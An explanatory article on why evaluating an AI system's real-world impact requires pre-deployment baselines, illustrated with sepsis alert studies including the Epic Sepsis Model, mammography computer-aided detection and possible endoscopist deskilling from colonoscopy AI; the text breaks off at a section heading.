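# Baselines Before Deployment: How to Measure What an AI System Changes in the Real World

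## What is a baseline, and what goes wrong without one?

A baseline is a set of measurements of outcomes and working practice that an organisation makes before it introduces an AI system, under the same definitions it will use afterwards. Evaluators need one to help separate the effects of AI from other changes, because the results people hope for or fear from AI, such as fewer hospital deaths, better grades or lost jobs, also happen for other reasons.

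Hospitals offer the clearest cases. Many use software that checks patient records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. In *Sepsis electronic surveillance and clinical outcomes*, a hospital introduced an alert of this kind in its emergency department and followed 24,118 urgent admissions, 5,657 of them after the alert went live. Little changed for the first two months. Over the next six, the risk of death among patients with sepsis was 36% lower than before the alert (95% confidence interval: 3% to 57% lower). Patients for whom the alert fired also got antibiotics sooner. On its own, the fall in deaths proves only that, among patients the hospital counted as septic, a smaller share died than before.

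### Why deaths fall anyway

Sepsis has become less deadly over the past two decades. In the intensive care units of Australia and New Zealand, mortality among sepsis patients without blood cancer fell from 33.1% in 2000 to 14.4% in 2021, according to *Sepsis mortality among patients with haematological malignancy admitted to intensive care 2000–2022*. *Epidemiology and outcomes of septic shock in Japan* reports a drop from 26.0% to 18.0% between 2010 and 2020 for sepsis without shock in Japanese hospitals. *Trends in mortality after a sepsis hospitalization* found a slower decline in a national registry, from 18.2% to 15.9% over thirteen years. A secular trend is a change over time that would have occurred without the system. At the Japanese pace, a hospital that installed nothing would still expect its sepsis mortality to drop by almost a percentage point a year. Mortality also varies by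 season. In the emergency department with the new alert, the estimated risk of death in September was 3.7 times the risk in April. The researchers adjusted for the month, which a simple comparison of two averages does not do.

Part of the decline may come from changes in how sepsis was counted. In Japan, the death rate among patients with sepsis without shock fell, but deaths from it per 1,000 inpatients rose from 7.0 to 8.2. Together, these figures imply that diagnoses rose from about 27 to about 46 per 1,000 inpatients. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence that growing awareness and financial incentives lead clinicians to diagnose and code sepsis more diligently. The extra diagnoses tend to be milder cases, which lower the death rate without saving anybody. A sepsis alert could easily have the same effect. In the hospital above,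 severe cases made up roughly 2.2% of admissions before the alert and 3.1% after it, although the researchers found no significant change in the risk of a sepsis admission. This is why a baseline requires the same definitions before and after.

Another problem is confounding, where some other cause affects the outcome and also tends to accompany the system. A hospital that buys an alert often trains its nurses, rewrites its standard orders and sets up a response team in the same months. In *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, the reviewers had difficulty separating the alert's effect from the effects of these other changes. In offices, workers who choose to use AI tools tend to be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes. A gap between users and non-users may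 therefore predate the tool.

A hospital reform that involved no AI showed how badly this can mislead. A medical emergency team consists of intensive care staff whom anyone on a ward can call to a patient who is getting worse. *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* (Bellomo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2003) compared four months before one Australian hospital introduced such a team with four months after. Cardiac arrests fell from 63 to 22 and deaths from 302 to 222, on nearly the same number of admissions. The researchers also looked up the same season two years earlier and found 275 deaths, which would make the fall 53 instead of 80. They conceded that the "before" months might have been unusually bad and asked for tests elsewhere.

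*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports such a test in 23 hospitals, 12 of which were randomly assigned a team. Arrests and unexpected deaths fell from their baseline levels across the two groups combined. In the study period, hospitals with a team recorded 5.31 arrests, unexpected deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions per 1,000 admissions and the others 5.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The trial does not prove that the teams are useless. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care, and the first hospital may have used its team better. But a before-and-after study would also have found an improvement at many of the hospitals that had no team to cause it.

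The same trial appears to show regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* illustrates this with blood pressure. Two readings taken minutes apart rarely agree, and the more extreme the first is, the further the second is expected to move back towards the average. In *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009) compared the trial's hospitals and found that those with the most cardiac arrests at baseline improved most, including those that had changed nothing. One hospital without a team went from 3.76 arrests per 1,000 admissions to 1.54. For the trial's combined outcome, Chen and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that teams help weak hospitals more. That explanation is hard to support for cardiac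 arrests, because improvement rose at least as steeply with the baseline rate in hospitals without a team. The same problem can affect evaluations of AI, since managers tend to buy an alert after a bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows with or without it.

### The half of the comparison that nobody sees

The effect of a system is the average outcome with it minus the average outcome without it, for the same people over the same period:

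effect = average Y(1) − average Y(0)

Here Y(1) is a patient's outcome if the hospital uses the alert, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. For patients in a hospital with the alert, Y(1) is in the records. Y(0) is the counterfactual, and no record of it exists because no hospital can treat the same patient in the same week both with and without the alert. Y(0) therefore has to be estimated from other data, and a before-and-after comparison uses outcomes from before the hospital adopted the alert.

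That substitution can hide harm as well as suggest a benefit that isn't there. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of an organisation whose results were already improving when it deployed a model. Its average result after deployment is better than before, but worse than if the earlier trend had continued. A simple before-and-after comparison would count the model as a success even though it did harm.

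Hospitals that did not adopt the system can supply a better estimate. Take an invented case:

| Share of sepsis patients who died | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting hospitals | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Other hospitals | 10% | 9% | −1 point |

The adopters' death rate fell by 2 percentage points in the before-and-after comparison. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the other hospitals from the change among the adopters: (8 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −1. The other hospitals' results suggest that the adopters would have reached 9% without the alert. They reached 8%, so the alert's estimated effect is a 1-point reduction. For every 1,000 patients, 20 fewer died than before, but an estimated 10 of them would have lived anyway.

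The subtraction works only if deaths in both groups would have moved in parallel had nobody adopted the alert. With two periods, this means that the average change in Y(0) from before to after is equal in the two groups. The adopters can still be richer or treat sicker patients, even if nobody measured either difference, as long as the resulting gap in deaths stays constant. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) shows that parallel trends can hold despite unobserved confounding of this sort. But the assumption can fail if a new cause starts to affect only one group midway. For example, the adopters might also have hired sepsis nurses in the month of the launch, and the nurses alone might have brought deaths down to 8%. The table would then look exactly the same even though the alert did nothing.

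Nobody can test the parallel trends assumption directly. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that it concerns the outcome adopters would have had without treatment in the later period, which nobody observes. Longer records help somewhat because they show whether the two groups used to move together, which analysts can't check with only one measurement before and one after. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) treats parallel earlier trends as a minimal requirement, whereas *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) calls them neither necessary nor sufficient. The later paper is logically right, since groups can follow the same trend for years and diverge in the month of the launch. The earlier paper's advice is still worth considering in practice, because an analyst whose adopters were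 already improving faster than everyone else would have to justify crediting the system with their later gains.

The result also depends on whether the analyst assumes that trends are parallel in percentage points or in proportion. If the adopters in the table had started at 20% while the others went from 10% to 9%, a parallel fall in points would take the adopters to 19%, but a parallel fall in proportion would take them to 18%. If the adopters then recorded 18%, an analyst using points would find a benefit of 1 point, while an analyst using proportions would find none. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) therefore recommends that researchers justify their choice of scale and report how far their conclusions hold if the trends were not quite parallel.

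### Prediction, action and outcome

Much of the published evidence on medical AI doesn't show whether patients do better. Researchers need separate data on whether a model predicts well, whether people act on its output, and whether outcomes then change.

Developers can measure how well a model predicts by testing it on old records, without altering anyone's care. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in a Thai hospital of a sepsis model with a high AUROC of 0.93. With the alert, 68.4% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% without it, and the median wait fell from 50 minutes to 46. This is a much smaller change than the model's accuracy might lead one to expect. Staff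 without the alert were already treating 89% of these patients within three hours, and an alert adds little where people have noticed the problem themselves. A mediocre model could help on a ward where nobody was watching for sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed commercial predictor, caught only a third of cases in the independent validation that *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites, but that result doesn't show how the model affected deaths.

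Staff can also change what they do without changing patient outcomes. In the trial of emergency teams, hospitals with a team had 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals, but there was no detectable difference in patient outcomes. Time to antibiotics and the number of calls are process measures, which record what staff do. Patients benefit only if the extra activity reaches the right people and helps them.

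The evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment is stronger than the evidence that they reduce deaths. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 22 studies and found faster treatment and a 19% lower risk of death. They judged most of the studies to be at low risk of bias, but only one was a randomised trial. Many of the rest compared an earlier period with a later one, during years when sepsis mortality was falling in several countries. The 19% reduction may be real, but we cannot distinguish it from that trend using studies of this kind. A wider review, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, includes 6 randomised trials among its 36 studies. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* found some improvement in time to antibiotics, but none of the high-quality studies it reviewed showed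 a difference in mortality.

Official advice on AI in British central government and public services makes this distinction. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) excludes tests against technical benchmarks and treats impact evaluation as needing its own approach and broader evidence.

### When earlier records are not needed

A randomised control group that runs at the same time can replace a baseline. If people are assigned to the system at random, the two groups would on average have had the same outcomes without it, so the control group's result estimates the counterfactual. Long-term trends, seasons and regression to the mean affect both groups alike, so they cancel out when the groups are compared. Frontier Economics points out that software suits this design because an organisation can randomise who has access, when they get it, or who is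 encouraged to use it. Where a system reaches a whole ward or school at once, the organisation can randomise which wards or schools get it, as in a cluster-randomised trial, or the order in which they start, as in a stepped-wedge trial.

The other exception is a harm that almost never happens by itself. For example, software that controls a drug pump might deliver a hundred times the dose the doctor ordered, with the faulty command recorded in the log. Y(0) is practically zero, so a single case is evidence of an effect. Sepsis deaths are different, because when 10 patients in 100 die even without the alert, nobody can tell from an individual chart which death the alert prevented or caused. Even the pump case depends a little on past experience, since somebody has to know that such overdoses were rare.

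Randomised trials still benefit from earlier records, most obviously in precision. If hospitals' results before and during a trial have correlation ρ, adjusting for the earlier results leaves roughly 1 − ρ² of the variance. Among the hospitals that received emergency teams, Chen and colleagues found that all eight correlations between periods were at least 0.65, and five exceeded 0.83. A correlation of 0.65 leaves about 58% of the variance and one of 0.83 leaves about 31%. These reductions are equivalent to making the trial 1.7 or 3.2 times as large, and collecting two months of baseline data costs much less than adding forty hospitals.

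Baselines also show whether randomisation produced comparable groups. In that trial, baseline rates of the combined outcome ranged from 0.58 to 19.83 events per 1,000 admissions, and the two hospitals with the highest rates were both assigned to the group with teams. One of them recorded 12.37 during the study period, which would look poor without the baseline of 19.83. For AI trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' expertise and familiarity with AI before randomisation, then checking whether the groups are balanced.

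Comparing two groups only at the end of a trial doesn't show changes that affected both. An alert might draw intensive care staff away from wards without it, which would raise deaths there and make the alert look better than it is. Doctors might also carry habits learned on wards with the alert to wards without it, which would make it look worse. Records from before the trial can show that the control wards changed, but they can't by themselves show whether the cause was a spillover like these or a longer-term trend. The MERIT study investigators found in this way that cardiac arrests and deaths had fallen across both groups, and the cause is still unsettled.

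## What happened with the sepsis predictors used in hundreds of hospitals?

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers have checked its accuracy on more than a million hospital visits, but far fewer have tested whether patients do better when staff can see its alerts.

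Sepsis accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, though they can be certain afterwards, as the researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. The delay might not explain all of that increase, because patients who wait longer may also differ in other ways.

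*Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) warned, however, that rushing emergency doctors leads to more misdiagnoses and unnecessary antibiotics. Both problems had appeared in pneumonia care after a proposal to judge hospitals by how quickly they gave antibiotics.

The model reads each patient's record about every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. Its inputs include age, vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and some of the treatments that staff have ordered, such as antibiotics. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

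risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the patient's data and the b's are the weights. Epic developed and checked the model on about 405,000 past visits at three health systems. Each hospital sets its own alert threshold, and Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8.

### The Michigan validation

The best-known test of the first version is by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their totals imply the following table:

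| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flagged, was 33% (843 of 2,552), so it missed two-thirds of the cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alert burden on staff was also heavy, since the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations.

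A hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more cases. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The most useful alerts are for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. The other 660 got timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves one potentially useful alert for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

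Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection to the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any single threshold. A higher threshold would also have increased the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds.

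The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US public health and insurance agencies. Singh, a member of that team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic later adopted the international consensus definition for the model's second version.

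*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled validations of the sepsis model's first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65, close to Michigan's, but with very large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments where nearly a third of flagged patients had sepsis, a much better rate than Michigan's. But the model's sensitivity was only 14.7% when the alert had to come within six hours of sepsis.

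### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders enter the record that the model uses. The model can then raise the patient's score because the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, they calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The strictest test kept only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

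| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model looked either very good or no better than guessing, depending on which scores the researchers included. Timing matters this much because in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria.

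Besides leakage, a lack of data could also explain the drop, since any model has less to work with early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so some of the decline probably comes from having less data. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, as one would expect if it also relied on doctors' suspicions. Epic responded that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and published evidence of benefits to patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

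### When COVID-19 arrived

The alert burden can change even when nobody changes the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, the hospitals were getting about 1,500 alerts a day. The University of Michigan turned off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

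Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. The total number of alerts also rose, so staff had more of them to deal with when they were already stretched. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were accurate. A hospital that compared sepsis deaths before and after early 2020 would have been comparing different patients as well as different numbers of alerts.

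### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

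These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model also held up when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors appeared to recognise sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. This is a clear improvement, but most alerts were still false alarms. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases:

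| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

The model had its best AUROC at MetroHealth, but its alerts there were less likely to be right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate among patients without it produces more false alerts than correct ones. In Michigan, for example, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959 visits, adding 163 false alarms, so 13% of its 188 alerts were right.

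The number of false alarms also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model once per patient or at every prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The number of false alerts for each true one was 6 per patient and 24 per prediction. The per-patient method uses each patient's highest score, but staff have to respond to alerts as they arrive. Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without local adjustment. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop with local adjustment, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window, so the per-prediction result from one unadjusted system probably doesn't represent all systems.

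The new version's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran it on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, with its scores hidden from staff. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the international consensus definition and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. In-hospital mortality was 21.9% among patients who met the quality-reporting definition and 18.7% among those who met the surveillance definition. A hospital that switched from the first to the second when it installed an alert could therefore record a fall of about 3 percentage points in sepsis mortality even if the alert prevented no deaths.

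An alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case, because the consensus definition recognises an infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. The model would then appear more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates with those from before the new version, and found no significant change. This suggests that switching versions didn't create extra cases, but all four systems had already been using the first version's alerts, so the comparison can't rule out an effect from those.

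A prediction made before the official start of sepsis may also come too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met the consensus definition. Sepsis is easier to recognize in a written case than on a busy ward, so this may overstate how early doctors act in practice. Even so, a model's warning could come two hours before a patient meets the definition and still be too late to change a good doctor's decision.

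### Accuracy and deaths

None of these validations shows how many deaths the model prevented or caused, because they test its predictions and don't estimate how many patients would have died without it. Wong, Currey and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure effects on mortality.

A rough calculation shows how much is missing. Take the 183 patients at Michigan whom the first version flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. Suppose that 15% of them would have died, that an alert would have brought every one of them antibiotics an hour sooner, and that each hour changes mortality by 4%. The alerts would then have prevented about one death in ten months:

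183 × 0.15 × 0.04 ≈ 1.1

If the alerts had saved three hours instead of one, they would have prevented about three deaths. If staff had ignored most of them, they would have prevented close to none. The 6,128 false alarms could also do harm, for example if a nurse left a sicker patient to answer one, and a single extra death would cancel the gain. The validations don't report the time saved, the share of alerts ignored, or the harm from false alarms, all of which matter at least as much as the AUROC.

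Michigan also could not have found an effect of this size by counting its own deaths. With 2,552 sepsis cases and 15% mortality, it would expect about 383 deaths, and that number would typically vary by around 20 in either direction by chance. But a difference of one death per hospital would add up to hundreds of lives saved or lost across several hundred hospitals. A hospital that turned on the alerts for all patients at once also had no current patients without alerts to compare them with.

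### A randomised test at MetroHealth

MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, Ohio, made that comparison with the first version. It initially ran the model in its emergency department for nine months without showing anyone the alerts. At a threshold of 5, the model flagged 89.5% of the patients with suspected infection who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care, and 27% of its alerts were correct. These figures aren't comparable with Michigan's, because the patients and the outcome were different. Of the alerts, 53.6% came before the patient had received antibiotics, so staff often still had time to act.

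MetroHealth did not know whether the alerts would help and worried that they might burden its staff. It therefore divided patients into two groups by the last digit of their internal ID number, which has nothing to do with how sick they are. When a patient in one group reached the threshold, a flag appeared on the department's patient board and a pharmacist got a notification. In the other group, the computer recorded the alert but kept it hidden, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the threshold in both groups.

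*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 598 patients between August and December 2019. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the visible alert and 3.0 hours without it (p = 0.039). Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days against 22.5 (p = 0.011). The two groups had similar rates of antibiotic and fluid use, so the faster treatment did not seem to come from treating more people.

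The effect on deaths is less clear. Thirteen of the 285 patients with a visible alert died in hospital (4.6%), compared with 25 of the 313 others (8.0%). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The counts are compatible with anything from about 7 fewer deaths per 100 patients with the alert to slightly more deaths.

The model helped at MetroHealth despite its poor validation results partly because the hospital used it only in the emergency department, where its alerts were right more often than across Michigan's whole hospital. What staff did after an alert probably explains the rest. Before the study, MetroHealth had trained its staff and standardised its response to sepsis for all patients, including those in the comparison group. The alert then gave doctors, nurses and pharmacists a shared signal to act on. Tarabichi reports that the median time from alert to antibiotic order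 was 0.6 hours with the visible alert and 1.4 hours without it. The time from the order to the first dose was also shorter, at 0.4 hours compared with 0.7. A better prediction would not have helped after the order, because a doctor had already decided to treat the patient, but a pharmacist who knew the case was urgent could still speed up the drug.

This also means the validations and the MetroHealth study don't really contradict each other. Tarabichi made the same point in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, saying that validation studies measure how the model does, not whether a physician does better with it. A model can miss many cases and still help with some of those it catches, as long as staff can check the false alarms with little effort.

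MetroHealth tested the flag and the pharmacist's notification together, so nobody can say how much either contributed. A hospital that installed the same model without involving its pharmacists might see no benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics with the model.

A larger trial is needed to settle whether the alerts reduce deaths. If they cut mortality from 8% to 7%, a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and MetroHealth had about 300 in each. Researchers have studied other sepsis tools on a larger scale, including an electronic screening alert in the randomised SCREEN trial and the predictors COMPOSER and TREWS in studies without randomisation. Those results can't be applied to the Epic model, because it uses different predictions and reached staff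 in different ways.

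## Which effects came to light only because earlier records existed?

In the United States, records from before adoption showed that an early form of AI for reading mammograms came with more false alarms and biopsies. In Poland, similar records pointed to a possible loss of skill among doctors who had worked with AI for a few months. As with the sepsis predictors, researchers had already tested how well the software detected disease, but those tests could not show either effect.

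### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A radiologist then decides whether the woman needs more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998. Early support came from laboratory studies in which researchers ran it on selected mammograms and counted how many of the cancers it marked.

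In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection software for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the software cost over $400 million a year.

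A large study of its effects in ordinary practice appeared in 2007, nine years after approval. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* describes the work of a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. The team collected records from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, covering 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, and used cancer registries to find out who had cancer. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during those years, so the team could compare their results before and after:

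| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms judged suspicious | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With the software, radiologists sent many more women for further tests and biopsies but found almost the same number of cancers. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whose mammograms radiologists cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Fenton's team estimated that reliably measuring the software's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms.

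The mix of cancers found also seemed to change, with ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) rising from 28% to 37% of cases. It tends to develop slowly, so finding more cases of it may save fewer lives than finding the same number of invasive cancers.

The laboratory studies missed the false alarms because they measured what the software marked, but the false alarms depended on how radiologists responded. The software put up to four marks on the average mammogram, with nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that pointed to a cancer. Radiologists dismissed most of the false marks, but acting on a few more than before was enough to send another 31 women in every 1,000 for tests.

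The earlier records also corrected the estimate of the effect's size. After adoption, specificity was 87.2% at the facilities using the software, compared with 89.2% at the 36 that never adopted it. Those results alone would have suggested that the software lowered specificity by 2 percentage points. But the adopters had started a point above the other facilities, so their specificity fell by 3 points. Regression to the mean could explain some of that fall, since the adopters began with better results than average, but it wouldn't be expected to take them well below the other facilities. The adopters' patients and radiologists were also similar before and after. Still, only seven facilities adopted the software, so some other change could have contributed.

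Lehman and colleagues later made a larger comparison and did not find the extra false alarms. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them read with the software. Specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it, sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. They compared mammograms from the same years instead of following facilities through adoption, so they would have missed a temporary rise in false alarms after installation. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Fenton's team found no sign that the effect faded. Digital images may also have contributed. Neither study found a clear benefit from the software, but it remains unclear whether its false alarms were a lasting problem.

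Lehman and colleagues did find a different possible harm. Among 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Radiologists may have paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked, which an earlier experiment had also suggested. However, this was a subgroup analysis, and most of these radiologists used the software for nearly all their mammograms, often leaving few unaided readings for comparison. By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the registries were digital and read with the software, so such comparisons were becoming harder. Fenton argued in 2015 that Medicare should stop paying for the software, in a commentary adapted in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

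### A possible loss of skill in Polish colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that these systems raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

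Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed when the AI was off. Four Polish centres had installed a system in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers collected results from about three months before the installation and three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

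| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). No test of the AI itself could have shown this, because the AI was off during those procedures. Developers can run a system on thousands of recorded colonoscopies and measure which growths it highlights, but the recordings can't show how a doctor will later search without it.

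A randomised trial could miss the problem too. If researchers had begun collecting data only after doctors started using the AI, they would have seen detection rates of 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, so the AI would have appeared to help by about 3 points. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but a bigger trial would have the same flaw, because the same doctors treated both groups. If working with AI had made them worse at working without it, the comparison group's results would be too low. This is a form of contamination, where a system influences people who are meant to be without it. Compared with the earlier records, however, detection was lower even with the AI on, although that difference could also be due to chance.

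Budzyń and colleagues suggest that contamination of this kind might explain part of the benefit in published trials. That would also fit the many observational studies that found no benefit from AI. But those studies have their own problems with confounding, and nobody has shown that doctors' skills declined in the trials.

### Other explanations for the Polish result

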